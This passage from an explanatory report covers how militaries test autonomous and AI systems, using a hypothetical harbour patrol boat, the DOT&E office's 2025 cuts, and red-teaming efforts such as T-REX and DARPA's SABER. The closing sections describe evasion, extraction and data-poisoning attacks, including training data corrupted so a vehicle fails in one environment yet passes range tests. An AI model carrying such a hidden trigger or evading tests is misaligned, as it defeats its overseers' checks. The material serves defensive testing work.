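The larger concern is the "reality gap", the difference between a simulated environment and the real one. A simulation might represent mist by lowering the contrast evenly across the picture, but real mist drifts in patches and leaves drops on the lens. If those drops cause the boat to make errors, even ten thousand simulated crossings will not reveal the problem. The Department of Defense therefore describes simulation as a complement to live tests, not a replacement.

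To validate a simulation, engineers predict the result of a live trial, run the trial and compare the two. They need to compare the spread of results as well as the average, because a simulation can get the average right and still miss dangerous cases. Suppose a simulation predicts that an unmanned boat will detect a fishing boat at 400 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. At sea, the average is also 400 metres, but the standard deviation is 120. If the unmanned boat needs 200 metres to avoid a collision, the simulation suggests it will always have room. With the spread measured at sea, and assuming a normal distribution, it would detect the fishing boat too late about one time in twenty.

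Engineers can validate the simulation against reality only in conditions they can stage at sea, but they need it most for conditions too dangerous or rare to stage. For example, they can compare simulated mist with real mist on a calm morning, but they have to trust the simulation for mist, heavy traffic and jamming together.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, including models of threats, so that programmes stop building their own. Sharing would save money and let more people find errors in the models, but an error nobody finds would affect every programme that uses them. The guidebook advises the government to own its simulations and keep them separate from the developer's, because a developer has an interest in the result.

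At the study's launch, its author, Josh Wallin, gave the example of an autonomous dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the program easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulation. This is strong evidence about simulated dogfights, but its strength as evidence about real ones depends on how closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and opponent match reality.

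Schmidt and Guertin note that car makers already do a lot of virtual testing. They think the military's task is harder, because a weapon has to work with many other systems from different contractors while an enemy adapts to it. They write that few projects have shown that model-based methods can replace true operational testing. They also want engineers to validate automated test tools extensively, and they reject letting a "black-box algorithm" certify a weapon without human judgement.

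Testers can learn more by mixing real and simulated parts. A real patrol boat on an empty range can receive radar signals from ships that exist only in a computer, and swerve to avoid a simulated ferry. This tests the engine, the rudder and the effect of waves, but not the cameras, unless the computer can also supply convincing pictures. A small, cheap boat can run the same software for early trials, but it will turn and stop more sharply than a twelve-metre boat, so it may pass trials that the larger boat would fail.

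### Looking for failures on purpose

Most demonstrations show a system doing its job, but in failure path testing, testers introduce a fault and watch what happens next. They might cut the patrol boat's radio link behind a headland, freeze its compass reading, fill its computer's memory or restart the computer during a tow. They can also feed the software large amounts of invalid input, a technique called fuzzing. The boat passes if it detects the problem, alerts the operator and switches to a safe fallback.

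Causing a failure on purpose is the direct way to test the lost-link response and the other fallbacks that designers chose on paper. It is also much quicker than waiting for one to happen. If the computer restarts on one patrol in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 patrols for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a restart, but they can cause one in a minute by pulling a plug.

But testers can try only the paths they think of, and a complex system has too many to try them all. They may also disagree on what counts as a pass. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers found it easier to obtain test procedures and expected results for normal than for abnormal behaviour. A captain, a safety engineer and a lawyer would agree on what the patrol boat should do on a clear day with a good link, but each might want something different when it has lost its link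 and its compass and a ferry is approaching.

Automated boundary search looks for the conditions in which success turns into failure. Suppose the simulated patrol boat avoids a fishing boat when visibility is 1,000 metres and hits it when visibility is 100. The search program tries 550 metres. If the boat succeeds, the program tries 325, and it keeps halving the gap. Seven runs find the boundary to within ten metres, whereas trying every ten-metre step could take about 90. Real search tools vary many conditions at once and concentrate on places where the results change quickly. Testers can then spend their few days at sea near that boundary rather than in conditions where the boat nearly always succeeds.

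The method depends on the simulation, so an unrealistic model puts the edge between success and failure in the wrong place. Halving works only if there is one edge. Suppose the boat handles thick fog by slowing down and clear air by seeing far ahead, but fails in thin mist because it does neither. A search that starts with the two successes may never test the conditions between them. Random runs across the whole range help, but people still have to set that range, and they can leave out thin mist because it sounds harmless.

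The guidebook treats adversarial testing separately from the search for weak points, because an enemy trying to exploit those weak points can change tactics after each attempt.

### A monitor that can take over

None of these methods can show that complex recognition software is safe everywhere. Runtime assurance reduces how much they have to show, because a simple monitor tracks the boat and takes control when the complex software is about to break a safety limit. The Department of Defense calls this monitor a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response.

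Suppose that the patrol boat must never come within 50 metres of another vessel. It travels at 15 metres a second, or about thirty knots. The monitor takes one second to react, and the boat then slows by 1.5 metres a second every second. The distance at which the monitor must act is the safety margin, plus the distance covered while it reacts, plus the stopping distance:

d = 50 + (15 × 1) + 15² / (2 × 1.5) = 140 metres

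This distance assumes the other vessel isn't moving. A vessel coming straight towards the patrol boat at 5 metres a second would travel 55 metres in the 11 seconds the patrol boat takes to stop, so the monitor would have to act at 195 metres. While the other vessel is further away than that, the monitor leaves the steering to the complex software. Inside that distance, the monitor cuts the throttle and records what happened.

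Engineers can check a rule like this far more thoroughly than millions of learned numbers. In some cases they can use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design follows its specification. Formal verification takes a great deal of work for large systems and is poorly suited to the physical world, so it works better for a small monitor than for the whole boat. The monitor also helps with updates, because most of the evidence about it still applies if engineers change the recognition software but leave the monitor and its connections alone. It also lets testers try riskier manoeuvres on the range, because it will stop the boat if the new software goes wrong.

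The monitor's weak point is its information. If it depends on the same recognition software that misclassified the fishing boat as a wave, it will also miss the boat and will not act. It needs a separate source, such as radar, but even on radar a low wooden boat gives a weak echo. It is also hard to write a simple rule that covers complicated conditions. The Department of Defense calls defining the safety boundary a "significant challenge", because the boundary may depend on speed, current, load, the other vessel's behaviour and several other things at once.

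Stopping may not be safe either, for instance in a shipping lane. An enemy who learns the rule could stop the boat at will by sending small craft towards it. If the monitor intervenes too often, crews will want to turn it off. It also adds software and computing work, and needs its own tests. It can prevent a collision but can't make the boat good at patrolling. Even so, it is probably the most useful of these methods for a system that will get frequent updates, because testers don't have to predict every mistake.

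### Testing after fielding

In a study ordered by Congress, the Defense Science Board looked at hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and AI. It found in its 2024 report that test methods have to mature alongside each of these new technologies. It also concluded that the Pentagon ties testing too closely to the stages of buying a weapon. People learn a lot about a system after its formal tests end, so the board wanted testing to continue into training and operations.

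The Pentagon has since put much of this into its guidance. In December 2024, *DoD Manual 5000.101* set procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2025 guidebook treats testing as one continuous activity from early research to service. According to the guidebook, however, current policy does not always support continuous testing, and contracts may not provide for it.

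Armed forces have a strong reason to keep counting failures after they field a system. Thirty patrol boats that each go out once a day complete 2,995 patrols in 100 days, while a single test boat would need eight years. The Department of Defense expects post-acceptance testing to become necessary because many of the most serious failures are very rare. But sailors and fishermen who did not volunteer for a trial will experience those failures. The evidence is also of little use unless somebody records near misses as well as accidents.

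To improve the earlier tests, CNAS recommends that contracts oblige suppliers to state which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new safety concerns, so that testers don't face "hidden AI". It also recommends that testers, users and programme offices agree on measures of performance early and revise them as they learn, because a system that scores highly at recognising ships may still patrol badly. The study suggests that test ranges adapt safety rules written for crewed vehicles, since losing an empty boat doesn't endanger a crew. That could allow many more trials, which the arithmetic shows are badly needed. However, a support boat capsized during a tow in 2025, which is a reason to check who else is nearby before relaxing those rules.

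Test evidence for AI agents, a newer kind of system, goes out of date even without an update. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and can keep a memory of earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see whether they would still work for such systems.

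Researchers identified eight assumptions behind the established testing methods and concluded that agents weaken all of them. Testers assume, for instance, that they can define the range of a system's behaviour, that it will behave the same way next time, and that they can learn about the whole by testing its parts. An agent's early mistake becomes the input for its later steps, so its success rate on single answers doesn't predict its success rate on a long task. An agent that has built up a week of memories is also no longer quite the system that passed the test, even if its code is unchanged. Even properly conducted tests may therefore not support a conclusion about the system in use.

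Richard and colleagues argue that the evidence from testing such systems cannot support a broad claim, such as that a system is reliable, but that narrower claims are possible as methods mature. They would limit the mission, judge the whole sequence of steps instead of the final answer, enforce some limits while the system runs, and measure how much results vary between identical runs. The decision to field a system then becomes "a continuing act". Where evidence is missing, they would have the approval expire under set conditions and make a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

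The study reviewed documents and included some expert interviews, but no agent tests of its own. It also left out whether people can supervise these systems, which may matter most to a commander with two minutes to accept or reject a plan. Its advice on when approval should expire would still suit a simpler machine. A navy could approve the patrol boat for one harbour, one software version and visibility above 500 metres, and require a new decision after six months, a near miss or any change to the boat's collision avoidance.

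## Does independent testing change what is fielded?

The Pentagon's operational test office can reject a poor test plan and tell Congress that a weapon doesn't work, but it can't cancel a programme or stop an armed force from using the weapon. Its findings helped get an unreliable minehunting drone cancelled in 2016, but they didn't keep the Predator out of service in 2001 and haven't stopped the Navy from deploying the Triton, a large surveillance drone. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30. A year later, GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

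### What the law lets the office do

Congress created the office in 1983 because it no longer trusted the armed forces to judge their own weapons. An August letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross gives the history (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The Senate voted for the new office by 91 to 5. In 1986 Congress added rules for live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see whether it and its crew would survive, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

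The office's director, abbreviated DOT&E, reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the services that buy the weapons. A major programme needs the director's approval for its operational test plan and must finish its first full operational test before full-rate production starts. The director must then report whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. An effective weapon lets ordinary users carry out their mission in the expected conditions, and a suitable one is reliable, available and safe enough to keep in service. The services' test agencies run most of the trials, while the office checks their plans and analyses the data.

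These powers leave a large gap because the law requires the test before full-rate production, not before first use. A service can declare that a weapon has reached "initial operational capability" and send it on real missions before the full test begins.

For the harbour patrol boat, the office could reject a test plan that used only steel ships at noon. If the boat then hit a wooden ship during the trials, the director could report the collision to Congress. But the Navy could still use the boats it already owned to guard a harbour, unless the defense secretary or Congress intervened.

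### Predator and the Remote Minehunting System

Predator had already flown over the Balkans for several years when the office reported in October 2001 that the aircraft was neither operationally effective nor suitable. Predator located targets inaccurately and had poor communications, and rain limited what it could do. Armed Predators began flying over Afghanistan that same month. The Air Force went on to buy 268 of the aircraft and flew them until 2018.

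Predator did have reliability problems. The Pentagon's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Reliability Study* (2003) put the rate of serious accidents at 43 per 100,000 flight hours for early Predators and 31 for the later model. Commanders seem to have accepted these losses because a drone that could watch a road for most of a day in clear weather was very useful, and no crew died when it crashed. The office and the commanders could both be right, because the office judged Predator against everything the Air Force said it should do, while commanders compared it with having nothing overhead.

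The Remote Minehunting System ended differently. Its diesel-powered vehicle ran just below the surface and towed a sonar, so that its parent ship, the Littoral Combat Ship, could stay outside the minefield. The Navy required an average of 75 hours between failures serious enough to end a mission, but in 2015 the system averaged 18.8 hours.

If failures occur at a steady rate, the chance of completing a mission of *t* hours is e^(−t/m), where *m* is the average time between failures. For a 24-hour mission, the two figures give:

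e^(−24/75) ≈ 73 per cent

e^(−24/18.8) ≈ 28 per cent

Defense Daily's *Testing Of Littoral Ship's Mine Hunting System Unrealistic, Pentagon Office Says* reports that a Pentagon office found that unrealistic tests by the Navy and the contractor had inflated the system's earlier reliability figures. This can easily happen without anyone falsifying data. For example, a vehicle that fails five times in 100 hours of minehunting averages 20 hours between failures. Adding 100 hours of gentle cruising without a failure raises the average to 40, although the vehicle still fails just as often when hunting mines.

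In its report for 2015, DOT&E also told Congress that the Navy had not yet shown that the ship could hunt mines effectively. That August the office's director, Michael Gilmore, warned the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer that the system's reliability had stopped improving nearly a decade earlier. John McCain and Jack Reed, the two senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, then challenged the programme in a letter. After an independent review, the Navy stopped buying the vehicle in early 2016.

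The test office therefore had help from two senators with influence over the programme's money. The Navy also still had its old minesweepers and could tow the sonar behind an unmanned surface boat instead. In 2001, by contrast, the Air Force had no ready replacement for Predator, and a war had just begun. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a bad test report plausibly matters most when the buyer has an alternative.

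### What the March 2026 report found

The office's latest yearly account, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers manned and unmanned weapons together. Its overall verdicts were mostly worse than usual:

| Verdict | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
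| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

One year's numbers are too small to show a trend. If the long-run rates still held, chance alone would produce four or fewer effective systems out of 11 about one year in five, and three or fewer suitable systems out of 13 about one year in seventeen. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, the office lacked the data to reach at least one of these verdicts.

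The Navy's MQ-4C Triton is a high-altitude drone that photographs ships and is supposed to intercept radio and radar signals. In January 2023 the office refused to approve the Triton's full operational test because the signals equipment was too immature to test realistically. The Navy declared the aircraft operational that summer anyway. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-4C Triton* (2025) found that the Navy lacked the two signals-capable aircraft required by its own definition of operational.

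By March 2025 the Navy had received 20 of the 27 Tritons it planned to buy, so any fault the full test finds will affect most of the fleet. It had already spent $83.1 million upgrading two of them to the latest version. In November 2024 it retired the manned aircraft that intercepted signals, although a 2011 law forbade this until the Navy had a replacement at least as good.

Navy officials told the auditors that waiting for full test results can delay useful equipment, and that they had recorded the faults and briefed the aircraft's users. This is a fair point about an aircraft that can do part of its job, and the photographic equipment seems to work about as well as it did in an earlier version. But the Navy gave up its old signals aircraft without knowing whether Triton could replace it. DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton*, a chapter of the March 2026 report, describes Triton's effectiveness in its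 main signals missions as still "unknown". The Navy had put five newer versions into service without operational testing, and had not shown a reliable way to collect the signals data.

The boats that replaced the Remote Minehunting System have also had problems. One version tows a sweep, which sets off mines by imitating a ship's noise and magnetic field. A 2022 test report found that this sweep system was available only 29 per cent of the time, according to Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026). Sailors also struggled to repair it, partly because the manuals were deficient.

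In *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, DOT&E still rates the sweep system "not operationally suitable" and can't determine whether the ship's whole minehunting package is effective. That package includes two helicopter systems that the Navy fielded in 2016 without a full operational test, and the programme office does not intend to do the missing evaluation.

In June 2025 the Navy secretary nevertheless certified that the package, together with other mine-clearing forces, could replace the old minesweepers in the Middle East. The Navy retired its four minesweepers in Bahrain that year. Iran reportedly began laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. Mike Sparks, a retired captain who once commanded one of the Bahrain minesweepers, told Military Times that he expects the new equipment to succeed, and recalled that people had doubted his ship as well. The Navy has not given the testers enough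 evidence to determine whether he is right.

The office's advice may have more influence on a drone that isn't in service yet. The MQ-25 Stingray is an unmanned tanker that will fly from a carrier and refuel other aircraft. In 2022 the Navy chose to base its production decision on flights of a prototype that Boeing owned and operated. DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* explains that the office rejected this evidence because the prototype differed from the planned aircraft in its fuel system, internal structure and communications, and because Boeing flew it from a ground station that the Navy won't use.

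The production decision then slipped, mainly because the test aircraft were late. In November 2025 the office approved a new overall test plan that it considered adequate. It has recommended a proper assessment, with the real aircraft and a carrier, before the drone enters service.

### Hegseth's reorganisation

Hegseth explained the cuts to the office in a two-page memorandum dated May 27, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The office was to keep 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Contract support was to end within seven days. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

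The office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed national missile shield, may also have helped trigger the decision. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported that it did, citing unnamed sources, but Hegseth's memorandum does not mention the project.

GAO's June 2026 report breaks down the authorised civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
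|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

GAO's briefing slides and most news accounts also give a starting figure of 126 posts, 37 of which the breakdown doesn't account for. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 were filled. On either count, the office lost about two-thirds or more of its civilian posts within weeks and later regained 15. Cyber assessment has almost recovered, but the areas that oversee most unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles have not.

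The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who held roughly the rank of a two-star general. A more junior official has less chance of persuading an admiral to repeat a test.

The number of weapons on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Published accounts disagree about the totals and about when the removals happened, but GAO took these figures from the office's own data. Staff cuts didn't cause all of the fall. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports GAO's finding that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, some because they had merged, some because the Pentagon had cancelled them, and some because the office had decided they no longer needed oversight.

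That last group is the hardest to interpret, because it is easier to decide that a programme can safely go without oversight when nobody is free to oversee it. GAO did not report how many of the 92 removals were made for each reason, so it isn't possible to say how many happened because of the cuts.

The effect on the remaining work is clearer. The office's action officers, who each assess particular weapons, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The office was short of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming that can disable a drone. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when the support contract ended, because the research centre IDA held the data.

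These officers said the cuts increase the risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They had an interest in the outcome, since they had lost colleagues and taken on more work. GAO reported this risk but no confirmed case of a hidden defect reaching troops. That is weak reassurance, because only a year has passed, undocumented defects are difficult to find, and many of the weapons concerned are still in development.

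### Avoiding tests through the middle tier

Action officers also told GAO that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The law setting out the office's oversight duties mentions major programmes but does not explicitly mention the middle tier. In fiscal year 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to look at more middle-tier programmes. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110.

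The officers were describing a possibility, and GAO did not publish an example of a service choosing the middle tier for this reason. The services may have chosen it for most of the 110 programmes simply because it is quicker. The Army used it for a family of small drones that helicopters release in flight to act as decoys or find targets. In its report for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E could not assess the drones' effectiveness because they were immature and had not been through operational testing. That is normal for an early prototype, but it becomes a problem if the Army buys large numbers before anyone can tell whether the drones are effective.

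GAO raised the possibility of writing the middle tier into the law. This would at least make someone responsible for checking, although 45 people could not closely examine all 110 programmes in addition to the major ones.

### Taking down the reports

The office can't stop a programme, so its influence depends heavily on what other people learn from it. On July 30, 2026, it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. According to Defense News, a defence official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

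Removing the links probably inconveniences journalists and congressional staff more than foreign intelligence services, although it is reasonable to worry about software that can read thousands of pages in minutes. Officials wrote these reports for the public, and anyone who wanted copies has had years to make them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that many of the files were still on the site in mid-August for anyone who knew the address. The law also requires an unclassified report to Congress, and a separate statute requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

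### Does testing slow fielding down?

In November 2025, Hegseth defended the wider changes by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops don't go without equipment they need. An independent testing office can make troops wait longer, because its staff may ask for a trial that the contractor has already run or hold up a test plan while they argue about the number of targets.

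The office accepts part of this criticism. It wants to reduce or eliminate the traditional separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from all three. If a contractor has already measured a drone's range in realistic weather, flying the same course again wastes fuel. But the office would still have to interpret the data independently, to avoid the kind of doubts raised about contractor influence on Aquila's test scores.

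The available figures give little sign that the office often blocks tests. In fiscal year 2025 it approved 87 individual test plans and rejected one. It often attached conditions, however, and the figures do not include the time programmes spent meeting them. The long delays to Triton and the MQ-25 came mostly from immature equipment and late production. The promised $300 million is only about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget proposed for 2027. By May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

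GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing compares a test to a "canary in the coal mine". Programmes start with optimistic plans for budget reasons, and a test then reveals that the plans were wrong. Skipping the test would leave the fault in the weapon, even though the test appears to cause the delay. GAO also found that the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes in 2025, up from 10 years across 82 in 2019. That increase came before Hegseth's cuts, so he had good reason to want a faster system.

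GAO proposes bringing testers in before the main decisions, while a fault is still cheap to prevent. It also looked at the acquisition and test strategies of eight programmes and found the same weakness as in the Pentagon's policies.

The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Pentagon had not addressed any of the recommendations by August 12, 2026. Hegseth had meanwhile ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure and reduce test oversight. Better ranges and simulations could make testing much faster. Restoring the test office's lost posts would not involve testers earlier unless the Pentagon also changed the rules that let a programme choose its design and sign a contract without consulting them.

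## What does red teaming find that ordinary tests miss?

Testers usually decide in advance what the harbour patrol boat will face. A red team, a group that acts as the adversary or critic, can watch how the boat responds and then try something worse. The team can also question the plan behind the tests. Red teaming is therefore good at finding failures that happen only when an opponent causes them on purpose, and failures that everyone on a programme has overlooked for the same reason.

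There is much less public evidence that armed forces fix what red teams find. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". Public descriptions of two recent American efforts, the field experiment T-REX and the research programme SABER, cover their methods but not their results.

### Three practices with one name

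People use "red teaming" for at least three activities, which tend to expose different failures:

| Practice | What the red team does | What it might find on the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging a plan | Looks for the assumptions that the plan depends on and checks the evidence for them | The plan needs an operator who is free to take over, but each operator watches six boats |
| Playing the enemy in a field trial | Opposes the boat and changes tactics when it responds | The boat follows one intruder and leaves the channel open to a second |
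| Attacking the AI | Tries to mislead the boat's software through its surroundings, sensors or data | The software misses a disguised vessel that a human lookout would recognise |

The Defense Science Board's use of "red team" includes groups that play the enemy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) calls such a group a "red cell" and uses "red team" only for people who analyse and challenge plans. A contractor who says that a weapon has been through red teaming could therefore mean that a few people spent an afternoon reviewing the planning documents, or that pilots spent two weeks attacking it.

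The handbook's method for reviewing assumptions starts with a written description of the plan. Reviewers mark the stated assumptions, then look for hidden ones, which often come with words such as "typically" or "generally". They ask what evidence supports each assumption, when it might be false and what would have to change if it were. They then rate each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported.

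Suppose the patrol boat's plan says that an operator can generally take over within ten seconds. A reviewer might find that this figure comes from trials with one operator per boat, although the Navy intends to give each operator six boats. A sea trial of a single boat would not reveal the problem.

Rehearsing a plan can also improve it without showing that its aim is wrong. The Defense Science Board lists Japan's preparations for the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor as an unsuccessful example of red teaming. The attackers sank or disabled most of the American battleships, as planned in their war games. But the planners never questioned their belief that battleships would decide the war, and the raid left the dry docks, workshops and oil stores largely intact, so the US Navy recovered quickly. The board had sixty years of hindsight, and the US Navy also ranked battleships above aircraft carriers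 in 1941. Still, without knowing how the war would end, a critic could have asked what the Americans would need in order to recover.

A red team, which plays the enemy, can expose limits that appear only when several things happen at once. Suppose a base's air defence stops 95 per cent of single drones but needs ten seconds to deal with each. A hundred trials with one drone at a time would give excellent results, but if six drones arrived within thirty seconds, the defence would have time for only three. Ordinary testers could plan that trial too, but a red team has a stronger reason to think of it because it is trying to win.

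Attacks on AI exploit errors that ordinary conditions seldom trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by when they occur in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An evasion attack changes what a working system senses so that it makes a mistake. A poisoning attack corrupts the system's training data. Other attacks extract information about the model or its training data, which may help with a later attack.

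### What a red team needs

The designers of a boat have good reasons to believe in it, so a red team needs to be independent of them. The Defense Science Board found that some red teams failed because the bureaucracy "captured" them, while others had so little contact with the programme that its managers dismissed them as sideline critics.

The UK Ministry of Defence warns that planners may resent outsiders, and that an unscrupulous manager can use a red team selectively to do a "hatchet job". It recommends a team of four to eight people, ideally six, that includes both experts and intelligent people who don't know the subject. Because formal teams take time and money, the 2021 edition of its guidance gives more space to quick checks that staff can do on their own plans. These checks are quick enough to use every day, but staff who review their own work lose most of the independence that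 a separate team provides.

How much a red team should know about its target depends on which enemy it represents. Since the early 1970s, a US Navy programme has looked for ways an opponent could threaten American ballistic-missile submarines. The Defense Science Board attributed the programme's long life partly to its access to details of the submarines. The programme also had stable funding, freedom to criticise, and a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections.

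From the early 1990s the Pentagon asked small red teams of young officers and civilian engineers to find ways of defeating its missile defences. It gave them no secret information because it wanted to know what a fairly unsophisticated opponent could do. The teams completed more than a dozen projects using commercial electronics and standard machine tools, and flight tests demonstrated several of their devices. Even so, the board could not tell whether their work had much effect on the missile-defence programme.

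The red team also has to be free to change tactics. The organisers of Millennium Challenge, a large American military experiment in 2002, had promised the officer playing the enemy commander some freedom of action. But the Defense Science Board concluded that the event became more of a demonstration, with an "orchestration of events that precluded free play". Troops can still get useful practice against a scripted enemy, but the organisers learn little about whether their ideas would work against a real opponent.

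Finally, someone with authority has to listen to the red team. The British handbook says the sponsor who commissions a red team should be ready to act on its findings. The American board asks managers to consider findings seriously while they can still change course, though it accepts that they may reject some. Managers often call in a red team only after most of the money has been spent, when changing course is harder, but a harsh review at the very start can kill a promising idea.

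A red team would be harder to ignore if each finding required a written answer. If the patrol boat's programme manager rejected a warning about wooden boats, they would have to give a reason that a later inquiry could read. The US Air Force's red team used a tougher measure, counting a success when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. This measure rewards useful work but gives no credit for correctly finding that a design needs no change.

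### Changing drone attacks at T-REX

The Pentagon's Technology Readiness Experimentation (T-REX) tests prototypes outside the laboratory on military problems. Federal News Network's *Through T-REX, DoD seeks to fill technology gaps* reports that most of the prototypes are in early development and that troops give developers feedback on the spot.

From August 16 to 28, 2026, an Air National Guard unit from Kansas was one of the main red teams at an event that focused on supplying forces under attack and also covered cheap, short-range air defence. According to the 184th Wing's *184th Point Defense Battle Lab Puts Emerging Technology to the Test*, the unit's operators flew small drones based on current threats. They attacked in swarms, changed the type of threat and varied their tactics to suit the system under evaluation.

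First Lieutenant Blake Elliott, who directed the attacks, wanted operators to face an opponent who kept creating problems they didn't expect. He said flying one drone at a system isn't the same as playing an adversary. "Finding a weakness here is a good thing," he said, because developers could still fix it before anyone depended on the system.

This method meets several of the conditions for useful red teaming. The attackers could change tactics, the developers were there to learn from them, and the unit had no product of its own to sell. But the 184th Wing published no results. Its account does not name the systems it attacked or report how many attacks succeeded, what weaknesses the red team found, or whether anyone fixed them.

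Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help an enemy, but the Pentagon could still publish overall results with and without an adaptive red team. If prototypes stopped 90 per cent of drones flying a fixed course but only 60 per cent when the red team could adapt, the figures would show how much the ordinary test had missed without revealing which prototype failed or why. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for the August event.

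At T-REX in 2024, engineers from the contractor GDIT changed their drone-tracking software in about eight hours, according to Federal News Network. After a repair like this, the red team has to attack the new version, preferably with different tactics, to find out whether the engineers have fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked one attack.

The drones were the attackers in August, so the event probably revealed more about defences than about how unmanned systems fail. A red team could test the patrol boat in the same way, for instance by combining decoys with jamming, which caused failures in separate trials in Alaska.

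### SABER: attacking the AI inside a vehicle

In March 2025, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to build an AI red team to serve as a model for others. Researchers had shown by 2014 that somebody who controls an AI system's input can manipulate the system. But according to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

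Those risks could be smaller or larger than laboratory results suggest. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that laboratory researchers often had full access to a model and exact control over its input. In the field, changes in light, weather, distance and viewing angle may spoil an attack. But an enemy could also combine deception, hacking and electronic warfare, and researchers had done little work on such combinations.

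The call for proposals also describes how somebody could corrupt a vehicle's training data so that its software performs badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. Ordinary testing could easily miss this failure, and repeating the range tests would only increase the testers' false confidence.

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". On the patrol boat, an attacker might instead target the cameras, the data links or the stored images engineers use for retraining. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told potential contractors that the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no test ground where they could combine digital and physical attacks.

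SABER's plan covers 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on an autonomous ground vehicle and nine on small rotary-wing drones, then two months writing up the lessons. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments of about a week. In the first, the team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline for judging the new ones. It gets no passwords or backdoors in advance. DARPA also plans to vary how much the team knows about its target, which should show how much keeping a design secret helps protect it.

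The red team tries to reduce the ground vehicle's average speed and the drones' rate of mission success. DARPA then scores the team's effectiveness, E, with a formula that also counts time and cost:

E = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and reflect how much P, T and C each matter. DARPA wants the score to rise 10 per cent above the baseline in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

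Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 kilometres an hour to 12, so that P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.4, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the score is:

E = 1 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2

If the team then halves the time and cost but slows the vehicle no further, the score becomes:
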